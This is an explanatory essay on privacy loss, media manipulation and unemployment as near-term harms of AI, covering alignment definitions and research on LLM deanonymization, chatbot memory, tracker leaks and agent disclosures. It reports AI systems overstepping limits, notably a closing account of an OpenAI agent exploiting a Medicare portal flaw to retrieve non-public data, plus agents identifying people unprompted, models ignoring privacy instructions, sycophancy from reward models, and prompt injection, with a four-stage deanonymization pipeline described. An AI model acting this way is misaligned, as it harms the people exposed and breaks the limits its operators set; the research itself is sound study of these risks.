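# Privacy loss, media manipulation and unemployment as near-term harms of unaligned AI systems

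## When a harm counts as the work of an unaligned system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can expose people's private information, change what they believe through the media they read and watch, and take over work they did for a living. For example, if a woman writes about her illness on a forum under a false name, a program could find her real name by comparing her posts with public profiles. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, imagine a developer called Mark, whose recommendation model keeps people on a social network but also drives them apart politically. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that over 100 experts helped produce, found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, including writing, but no effect on overall employment.

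These are near-term harms in the sense that systems already in use, or close relatives of them, can cause them. Nothing follows about how large the damage is or how long it lasts. Much work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI, has concentrated on future systems and on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to drawing the field's borders there. On their account any research that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to it, including work on privacy, misinformation and economic harm. (A present harm might also make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one, but that link needs its own argument.)

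Whether privacy loss, media manipulation and unemployment are all the work of "unaligned" AI, as people often claim, depends on what behaviour the system's training encouraged and whose wishes count.

### The systems and their training

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. Developers feed examples to a network of simple processing units instead of writing rules for these tasks. When the network gets something wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and gives the model broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model for use, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they dislike.

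An AI agent is a model connected to software that gives it tools such as memory, a web browser or control of a computer. It can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. This means an agent can leak a secret by emailing it to someone, as well as by revealing it in a reply as a chatbot can.

A recommender system chooses and orders what a person sees, such as posts, videos or products. It typically predicts how that person will react to each item and puts the items with the best predicted reactions at the top.

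Training needs a target that a computer can score, but what people want from these systems is rarely easy to score. Developers therefore use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as clicks or approval ratings. A chatbot's developer, for example, wants accurate and helpful answers but cannot check millions of them. Instead, people often compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This process never measures helpfulness directly. If the raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, agreement raises the score just as accuracy does, and the chatbot may end up flattering its users.

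Training searches for the behaviour that scores highest on a proxy for what the developer values. The developer chose the proxy because, across ordinary behaviour, its score rises with that value. A hard enough search can still find behaviours that raise the score while lowering the value. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, as Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Stronger optimisation against a proxy first improved performance on a better measure and then made it worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the underlying goal once people optimise for it.

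### The narrow sense and the broad sense

Alignment usually means that an AI system acts in accordance with human intentions or values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, pointed out that an AI that follows a person's instructions may differ a lot from one that follows their intentions, preferences, interests or values. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to conflict with "human intentions, values, or norms", which may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Writers use the term across this range. OpenAI, on its alignment blog, treats a user's growing distress over a conversation as a possible sign of misalignment with that user's needs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the word to companies, arguing that communities lose control because AI companies' goals are misaligned with theirs.

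The term "unaligned" is mostly used in two senses. In the narrow sense, a system is unaligned when it pursues something its operator did not intend. The operator is the company, government or person that deploys the system and sets its task. In the broad sense, a system is unaligned when it works against the interests of its users or of society, even if its operator is content. Korinek and Balwit make nearly the same distinction and call the two properties direct and social alignment.

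They identify three points at which direct alignment can fail. The operator may not have worked out what they want, may fail to convey it, or may convey it to a system that then acts on it badly. In one example, a phone assistant is told to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. and wakes its owner's boss instead of calling the owner's brother Jonathan. Such failures need not be serious. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a system that values humans drinking green tea slightly too much, which would count as misaligned but would not be worrying.

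Mark's recommendation model is harder to classify. Korinek and Balwit give two versions of his story. In the first, he is dismayed to learn that the model increases polarisation, and they call this a failure of direct alignment because he gave it too narrow a goal. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and does not change course, which they call a failure of social alignment. The goal (maximise engagement) and the effect are the same in both versions, which differ only in how Mark responds.

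Großmann's discussion of intention explains why this happens. An intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the person would have endorsed, and it is easy to reconstruct after the event. The model was aligned with Mark's instruction in both versions, but in the first it was unaligned with what he would have endorsed. Großmann proposes fixing the intention in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known at the time. Without that precaution, even the narrow sense is hard to apply, because any operator can claim afterwards that it never meant the harm.

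### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, people commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Accidents happen when a system behaves in unintended ways, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse happens when people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act out of malice, such as by faking a video to disrupt politics. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a great deal. Their "structural perspective" also covers harms that arise because a technology changes the incentives around it, even when the system works as intended and nobody obviously misuses it.

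Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railways of 1914. Mobilisation by rail depended on interlocking schedules, which forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions. On one prominent but disputed reading, this helped to bring on the First World War, even though the trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list labour displacement and privacy erosion among the possible structural effects of AI, because it can lead employers to prefer machines to workers and can make data easier to collect, share and profit from.

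Misuse, accidents and structural harms differ in what would have prevented them. Changing one malicious person's motives or access would have helped prevent misuse, and more competence or caution from one engineer would have helped prevent an accident. For a structural harm, changing any single person's behaviour leaves the risk roughly the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a similar criterion, but divides what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call accidents into misalignment and mistakes. It is misalignment if the system knew, in a very expansive sense of knowing, that it was causing a harm the developer did not intend, and a mistake if it did not know. Outsiders will often be unable to tell the two apart.

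Real events can also fit more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Calling an event an "accident" does not clear anyone of blame, either. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX disasters even though they were accidents, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

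### Three questions and three cases

The division becomes a usable test as three questions:

1. Did the system depart from what its operator intended?
2. Did the operator intend the harm, or accept it as the price of something else?
3. Did the harm need anyone's intention at all?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the system is unaligned in the narrow sense. If it is no, the other two questions help to separate misuse from structural harm. The third question is of little use for accidents, since they don't require intention either.

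For example, a clinic deploys an assistant to handle appointments. A caller asks what time his neighbour's visit is so that he can drive her there, and the assistant also tells him her diagnosis, which he did not ask for. The developer had trained the assistant on approval ratings, and raters had preferred fuller answers. The clinic's rules forbade such disclosures before the assistant took its first call, so the assistant clearly broke them, and nobody has to work out afterwards what the clinic intended. The clinic neither wanted the harm nor accepted it, but it would be accepting the harm if it learned of the fault and left the assistant running.

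If a government runs face-recognition software over footage of a demonstration and gets a list of who was there, the software has done what the government asked, and the demonstrators' loss of anonymity was the purpose. This is misuse in the ordinary sense of deliberately causing harm with a tool that does what its user wants. (Shah and colleagues reserve the word for users who act against the developer's intent, so a government that built the software itself would fall outside their definition.) Better alignment in the narrow sense would only make the search work better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue similarly in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse of future general AI. But if the software names the wrong person, that error is a departure, and the first question has a different answer for that person.

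Finally, an insurer replaces its claims clerks with a model that processes claims reliably. The model does what the insurer intended. "Misuse" also seems the wrong word, because the insurer wanted lower costs and accepted the dismissals as a side effect rather than aiming at them. The harm didn't require anyone to want it. If this insurer had kept its clerks while its rivals automated, it might have lost the business, and the clerks their jobs. The classification does depend on scale. The insurer's decision made the difference for the clerks in that office, but it made almost no difference to clerks as an occupation, and at that level the harm is structural.

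Only the clinic's assistant is unaligned in the narrow sense. Bengio and colleagues use a compatible classification with three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put manipulation under malicious use and labour-market effects under systemic risks, so neither counts as a malfunction.

### The dispute over the broad sense

It sounds perverse to call the face-search system aligned when it serves a ministry against the people in the street, and there is no obvious reason why the ministry's satisfaction should settle the matter. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) holds that asking whether a system is aligned requires asking for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Korinek and Balwit use the economic concept of an externality, an effect on other people who did not agree to it and are not compensated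 for it. Their examples include surveillance, the manipulation of consumers and the displacement of workers. A selfish operator has no reason to count such harms, so anyone who checks only whether the operator got what it wanted will miss them.

A coal plant also harms the public while satisfying its owner, and calling it unaligned tells us little. Großmann argues more generally that if a harmful result is itself the evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that no one can test. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2000. Its work might have matched everyone's intentions at the time, but if Transformers later did severe damage, judging the system by consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect.

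Korinek and Balwit have a partial reply, because they judge a system by what society would choose, and a harmful system can meet that standard. They concede that society has no complete ranking of outcomes. Condorcet showed in 1785 that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and also C to A, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty affects voting rules in general. But people do agree on some rankings, and a system is socially unaligned only when its choices contradict one of those. A company's AI that takes customers from a rival imposes a large loss but still meets the standard, because society permits competition. They write that a system that creates a lot of value but eliminates some jobs may "well be worth implementing". By that standard, the insurer's model is not clearly unaligned even in the broad sense.

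This stops the broad sense from covering every harm, but it settles only the cases where people already agree. They largely agree about leaking a diagnosis, but not about the clerks. Korinek and Balwit hold that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to be worth any benefit, while a government that runs such a system evidently disagrees. The coal plant also remains a problem, since the reply doesn't distinguish AI from other technologies that harm bystanders.

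The narrow sense is therefore better for explaining what caused a harm, and the broad sense is useful mainly when the speaker says whose interests suffered. The choice of sense also affects which remedy people pursue. Korinek and Balwit propose more robust implementation for failures of direct alignment, and laws, norms and other governance for failures of social alignment. For example, retraining the face-search model would not help the demonstrators, and a ban on face search would not have kept the neighbour's diagnosis private.

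## Privacy loss by inference: identifying people from what they have already made public

Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person. Suppose a woman writes about her illness on a forum under a false name, and over three years she mentions her town, her job as a school librarian, a half-marathon she ran and the month her second child was born. A stranger could work out her name by comparing these posts with a staff page and a list of race results, even if the forum protects her email address and nobody breaks into her account. Because she published every clue herself, it is not obvious that anyone has invaded her privacy.

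### Three accounts of privacy

On the secrecy account, privacy is the concealment of facts, and people give it up for any fact they make public. The legal scholar Richard Posner took roughly this view in the 1970s. The librarian's posts are not secret. It is harder to say whether her identity was, because she never published the fact that she was the patient on the forum, but that fact followed from public information. If a fact stays secret as long as it is hard enough to work out, then her privacy depends on how easily other people can search.

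Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) is the usual source for the control account, which defines privacy as people's ability to decide what others learn about them. The librarian chose to publish each post, but she did not choose to reveal what the posts show together, and she may have been unable to foresee it. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 people in the US judged what a language model could infer from snippets of text and did little better than chance. The control account can therefore explain why her choices don't amount to consent. But it also seems to rule out inferences that few people would object to. A neighbour who sees her limping and guesses that she is injured has learned something about her without her permission.

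The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a third account, contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. These norms cover who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on. On a patient forum, other patients may read about the librarian's symptoms and reply, but no one may report them to her employer. If the stranger sends the employer her name and diagnosis, this is a violation even though every post was public, because the recipient and the terms have both changed. The neighbour's guess breaks no norm, and police who unmask a blackmailer by the same method probably don't break one either.

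Contextual integrity handles this case best, but it depends on settled norms, and a general discussion site may not have any. Norms can also change to match practice, so if everyone came to expect automated identification, it might stop counting as a breach. Nissenbaum's answer is to judge a new practice by the purposes of the setting as well as by habit. Automated identification would defeat the purpose of a patient forum if it made patients afraid to ask questions.

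### Practical obscurity

For most of the web's history, people could rely on nobody taking the trouble to identify them from what they had made public. This protection, which comes from the effort of searching, is called practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it held that the FBI could withhold a person's compiled criminal record even though the entries were already public in scattered courthouses. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the assumption that deanonymization is possible in theory but too expensive to carry out widely.

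The assumption failed early for data in tables. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that zip code (the US postal code), sex and full date of birth single out 87% of Americans. Voter lists contain all three alongside names, so anyone could link the lists to medical records with the names removed. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* recounts that Sweeney found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, this way.

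John D. Cook's rough calculation shows why birth date, sex and zip code are often enough to identify someone. There are 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life, which makes 56,940 combinations, while an average zip code has about 25,000 residents. If people were spread evenly over the combinations, the chance that nobody else in your zip code shared yours would be (1 − 1/56,940)^24,999, or about 64%. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated Sweeney's study with the 2000 census and got 63%. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, replacing the zip code with the town lowers Sweeney's figure to 53%, and replacing it with the county lowers it to 18%.

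People's tastes can also identify them. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, scored each record by how well it matched a few ratings that an attacker might know, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. They accepted the best match only if it scored much higher than the second best. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates off by up to 14 days, were enough to single out 99% of the records. Using public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, they found the Netflix records of known users, which included signs of their politics. They also pointed out that the damage lasts, because once a viewing history is linked to a name, any new pseudonym the person uses to mention the same films can be traced to that name.

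This attack had to be designed by experts and needed ratings and dates in neat columns. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents the same kind of task, with instructions in plain language. Given only two imprecise ratings and 1,000 candidate records, an agent running GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the 2008 method and 53% for an agent running Claude 4.5.

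### From guessing attributes to finding names

Personal information was harder to extract from ordinary writing than from ratings until language models could read the writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied attribute inference, the working out of facts such as age, income or location that a writer has not stated. In their example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

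Researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled eight personal attributes by hand, including income, sex and location. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who were sometimes wrong themselves. GPT-4 was 240 times as fast as the human labellers, at about a hundredth of the cost. It still identified location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%, after a commercial tool removed every explicit mention of places.

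A list of attributes is not yet a name. Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process, in two ways.

In the first experiment, researchers gave an AI agent a description of a person and let it search the web to identify them. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network, so that the agent's answers could be checked. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing the user's name, account names, web addresses and other direct identifiers but leaving in employers, interests and the names of colleagues. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer in 86 cases. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

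The agent's precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). Its recall, the share of true matches that it found, was 67% (226 of 338). An attacker who guesses only when very sure gains precision but loses recall. The agent did worse on two small sets of Reddit users. It found 13 of 25 academics, with 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with 90% precision.

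The agent depends on a search engine that outsiders can't inspect, and it gives one result instead of an adjustable trade-off. The second test therefore used a fixed pool of candidates and a pipeline of four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns a person's posts into a short profile of facts, interests and habits.
2. **Search.** An embedding model converts each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and a program retrieves the nearest candidates.
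3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlist with the target and picks the best match. In some tests it may decline to pick, and a stronger model then checks the pair.
4. **Calibrate.** The system ranks its matches by confidence, and the attacker keeps those above a chosen threshold.

Lermen and colleagues ran the pipeline on three datasets. For one, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, as a stalker who knows the victim's name might. For the other two, they split individual Reddit accounts in two and tried to match the halves. The correct matches are therefore known for certain, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. The older method in the table is adapted from the Netflix attack.

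| Dataset | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users' posts in a large film community and in smaller ones | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' comments before and after a one-year gap | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

Most of the gain on the first dataset came from the third stage. Search alone reached 4.4% recall at 99% precision. The film result is low because the profiles contained only opinions about films, and about half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Among users who had mentioned ten or more films, recall at 90% precision was 48%. The librarian's risk also grows with each detail she adds.

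### When most people have no match

In all three tests, every target had a match in the pool. A real attacker working through a list of names can't count on that, so their precision would be lower.

If wrong guesses stay equally rare per profile, the pipeline's precision falls as fewer of the people on LinkedIn have a Hacker News account. With 10,000 LinkedIn profiles and recall rounded to 45%, the pipeline finds 4,500 people if all of them have an account and, at 99% precision, makes about 45 wrong guesses. If only one in ten has an account, it finds 450 people and still makes about 45 wrong guesses, so precision drops to about 91%. If one in a hundred has an account, it finds 45 people and wrongly names about 45 others, so precision is about 50%.

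Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

Precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match, R is recall, W is the rate of wrong guesses for targets who have a match, and F is the rate of guesses for targets who have none. The example assumes that F and W are both 0.45%. F could well be higher, since there is no true match to outscore a lookalike. If F were 2% and one target in ten had a match, precision would be about 71%.

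Their own analysis used the Reddit accounts split in time, added 5,000 targets who had no match, and left out the final ranking stage. They made the attacker's threshold stricter as needed to keep precision at 90%, rather than holding it fixed and letting precision fall, and measured the remaining recall. Recall never fell below about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

The evidence for that last figure is weak. At 9% recall and one match per 10,000 targets, 90% precision requires no more than about one wrong guess per million targets. A test on 5,000 unmatched people could support that rate only if it produced no wrong guesses, but a true error rate of one in 5,000 could easily give the same result, and then about 96% of the guesses would be wrong. The analysis does support the weaker claim that a cautious attacker can still identify some people when matches are fairly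 rare.

### People who were not hiding

The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their names, so they had little reason to be careful in their posts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall may be lower for people who are trying to stay anonymous, though they expect the rate of wrong guesses to change less. They also acknowledge that the models had probably been trained on Hacker News and Reddit posts.

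In a later test, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations identified 47–48% of these people. Three models working from memory, without web search, still identified 15–28%. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the answers that the models themselves rated high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the people in this test had also chosen to be public.

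The best evidence on people who expected anonymity comes from 1,250 interviews about people's work, which the AI company Anthropic published with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that their AI agent had identified nine. Wen and Li tried to identify all 1,250 interviewees and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Only Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so both teams had to check matches by hand and could not count correct guesses they were unable to confirm. Even so, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 67% to the risk for an ordinary person in one short interview, who has revealed far less than someone with years of posts.

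### Applying the three questions

If a stalker uses an agent to find the librarian, this is misuse, because the agent does what the stalker intends and the stalker intends the harm. If the agent names the wrong woman, it fails to do what the stalker wanted, and the harm falls on someone who may never have posted anything. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model settled on someone else, it named a specific wrong individual 82% of the time.

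Agents can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymous, with exactly one person in both. In one task, the user asked only whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Across harmless tasks like this one, Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the person 77% of the time, o4-mini 40% and GPT-5 13%. It is debatable whether this makes the models unaligned in the narrow sense, because the tasks required both tables and a user who had not mentioned privacy might have seen the match as thorough work.

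A model that identifies people after being told not to is clearly departing from its instructions. Llama 4 Maverick did this in Wen and Li's test, naming someone in 139 of 143 interviews. When Ko and colleagues told the models to protect privacy, the rates fell to 7% or less, but the analysis was somewhat worse.

The loss of practical obscurity itself is a structural harm. Forums keep old posts open because readers find them useful, and AI companies improve search and reasoning for many other reasons. Together these choices make everyone cheaper to find. The librarian may stop asking about her illness even if nobody ever looks for her, and no single forum or company could restore the old cost of searching. (Governments that unmask critics do so on purpose, and the same fall in cost helps them.)

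### Defences

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this use of their models, because the pipeline consists of requests to summarise, search and rank, each of which looks harmless. Two of Wen and Li's five best configurations use models with downloadable weights, which people can run without the developer's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying, which would at least slow an attacker down.

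Telling a model not to identify people only partly works, and an attacker who writes the instructions would leave this one out. On interviews whose subjects at least one configuration had previously identified, the instruction cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved that name, and in 58% it still described the person's distinguishing details.

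Those who publish data can do more to prevent identification. Standard software masks names, places and dates, but after masking at least one configuration still identified 85% of the same interviews, because a job described in ordinary words can be as distinctive as a name. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a system that first uses a model with web search to list the details that could identify a person. A language model then rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details, fills the gaps with vaguer wording and chooses the version that reveals least. Of 53 Anthropic interviews that attackers had identified, three attacking models could still identify between none and seven after this rewriting, compared with 26 to 40 after standard masking. The rewritten interviews kept 72–76% of the information the researchers wanted to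 preserve, while masking kept 96%. Li and colleagues do not claim that the protection will hold against future models.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) proposes that people who use chatbots through anonymising services add text to their conversations to mislead programs that try to identify the author. Both defences work on text that its owner still controls, but the librarian's posts have been public for years, and she cannot edit the copies that other people have made.

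## Privacy loss by disclosure: what AI services collect, remember and pass on

Suppose the librarian stops posting on the forum and asks a chatbot about her illness instead. The company that runs the chatbot receives every word along with her email address, so nobody has to work out who she is. The chat still feels private because no other patients read her questions. The company may save the illness in a profile, let advertisers see the topic or use the chat to train a later model. An AI agent working for her may also mention the illness to someone else.

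People tell chatbots a lot about their health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model labelled 21% of the conversations as containing personal health information, which included diet and sleep habits as well as symptoms and HIV. Software had already replaced names and places with placeholders, so the original chats were probably more identifiable than the donated text.

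### What the chatbot remembers

ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, either on request or without being asked, and draw on them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, measured how often each happens. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the US, who requested copies of their chat histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 saved notes. The user's preceding message contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that" in only 84 cases (4%), so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% unprompted.

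A search for set phrases misses some requests for a note, such as "call me Sam from now on". Zaman and Hoque also searched for misspellings and for equivalent phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and still classed over 95% of notes as automatic. The exact share is uncertain, but the results were almost the same for two quite different groups of users.

OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so automatic saving alone does not depart from what the operator intended. But OpenAI also says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the notes, about 144, contained data that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health. Even if all 84 requests had concerned such data, about 60 sensitive notes would have been saved without a request. That number is rough, because GPT-4o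 did the labelling and agreed with human labellers only 74% of the time. If it is close to right, ChatGPT sometimes did what OpenAI had trained it not to do, which makes it unaligned in the narrow sense.

A saved note changes how long a fact lasts and where it turns up, even though the company already had the information from the chat. The librarian might be planning a lesson with a colleague at her screen when the chatbot mentions her illness. Zaman and Hoque also found that the notes tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits.

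Both studies examined notes that ChatGPT saved one at a time. In 2026 OpenAI announced "dreaming", a background process that builds a memory of the user from many conversations. This may make it harder to trace a remembered fact to any one message, or to tell whether the user asked ChatGPT to remember it.

### What outside trackers receive

Most commercial websites load trackers, small programs from other companies that record what visitors do. A typical tracker sends its owner the page's title and address, often with a cookie that lets the owner recognise the same browser later. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot's website typically gives each conversation its own page, with an automatic title that sums up what the user asked, so the same tracker sends that summary to its owner.

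In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited 42 chatbot platforms in May 2026. They opened accounts, accepted all cookies and asked the general-purpose chatbots about the weather in a city and then for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. They told the health chatbots about symptoms of anxiety and asked the legal ones about immigration status. Then they searched all the browser's outgoing traffic for the conversation's title and the exact words of the prompt.

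| What outside trackers received | General chatbots (25 tested) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 |
| User's exact prompt | 4 | 5 |
| Conversation title or prompt, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Both of these, sent to the same company | 8 | 7 |

A company that receives both the conversation and the email address can identify the person who had the conversation. On eight of the 15 platforms in the last row, the two were sent in a single request or with a shared identifier. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both together to Meta and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On the other seven platforms, the company would have to match them another way, such as by the user's internet address. Education and legal platforms mostly sent the email address as a hash, a scrambled version that is always the same for a given address.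 Hashing offers little protection from a company that already knows the address, because the company can hash its own list and compare.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested nine of the leaking platforms with a browser that logs what each program on a page reads. Six leaked the conversation's title or the prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine leaked the title when the user returned to an earlier conversation, so an audit that stopped after one question would have missed three of them. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, where any tracker could read it.

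These results show what the trackers' owners received, but not whether they used it. Accepting all cookies may also have raised the numbers. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a study of nine prominent services by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, found that some trackers start only after the user accepts optional cookies. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on material such as conversation titles, prompts, screenshots or web links to conversations. On several services, anyone with the link could open the whole conversation.

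These leaks can happen without any fault in the language model. The first question is whether the system departed from the operator's intentions, and it did not, because the trackers do what the operator installed them to do. The second question, whether the operator intended or accepted the harm, is harder. Several platforms state in their privacy notices that they do not share data for targeted advertising, and Bekos and colleagues suspect that operators had not thought through what ordinary trackers would pick up on a chatbot's pages. An operator who learns of the leak and leaves the tracker running has accepted the harm, like Mark in the second version of his story. The harm is not purely structural, because a single operator can stop the leak on its own site.

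### What a model memorises

Some providers also train later models on their users' chats, depending on the user's settings. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. It can improve its predictions for most sentences by learning general patterns, but it can learn to predict a stranger's phone number only by storing the digits in its weights. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, and larger models memorise more.

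To measure memorisation, researchers give a model the opening of a document from its training data and check whether it reproduces the next part word for word. If they don't have the training data, they can generate a lot of text and look for exact matches on the web. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that they had selected as likely to contain memorised text. They confirmed that 604 did, and the memorised text included names, phone numbers and email addresses.

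In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began printing other text, including passages memorised from its training data. About $200 worth of requests produced more than 10,000 of these passages. Post-training had taught ChatGPT to converse rather than recite, but had not removed the passages from its weights.

These models are old, and their results do not give a rate for the models of late 2026. The results are also weak evidence about the librarian, because a private chat would probably appear only once in the training data, while web text often appears many times. A developer can test this risk more directly by inserting an invented secret into the training data once. If the trained model assigns that secret a higher probability than similar secrets that were not in the data, it has memorised some of it.

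Memorisation is an unintended result of training on a proxy objective. The developer wants a model that handles language well and trains it to predict text, but for a few strings the best prediction is an exact copy. The model can then recite someone's phone number to a stranger without anyone having intended harm.

### What an agent passes on

An agent with access to the librarian's email can reveal her illness to anyone she writes to. Suppose she asks it to move a staff meeting. It finds a hospital appointment in her calendar and gives that as the reason, though she didn't want her colleagues to know about it.

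Tests for this failure often use contextual integrity as their standard. Researchers start with a norm, such as that a person's colleagues should not learn about their hospital appointment. They then invent emails and calendar entries that contain the private detail, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether its final message reveals the detail. In PrivacyLens, a 2024 test of this kind by Yijia Shao and colleagues, GPT-4 leaked private information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

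Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are out of date. A more useful finding is that the models did better when researchers asked them whether sharing a detail would be acceptable. They could often recognise the norm in a question and still break it while carrying out a task. A developer therefore has to check what the agent sends, not just how it answers questions. The developer also has to check that the agent finishes the job, since an agent can avoid leaks by sending nothing.

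Outsiders can also cause leaks through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. For example, a hidden instruction could make the agent send the user's files to a certain address. The attacker is misusing the agent, but the attack works only because the agent departs from what its user wanted.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. Before the break-in, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

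Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. It found that it could run instructions on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It used this flaw to read parts of the program files and settings, list other files and create a small test file. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

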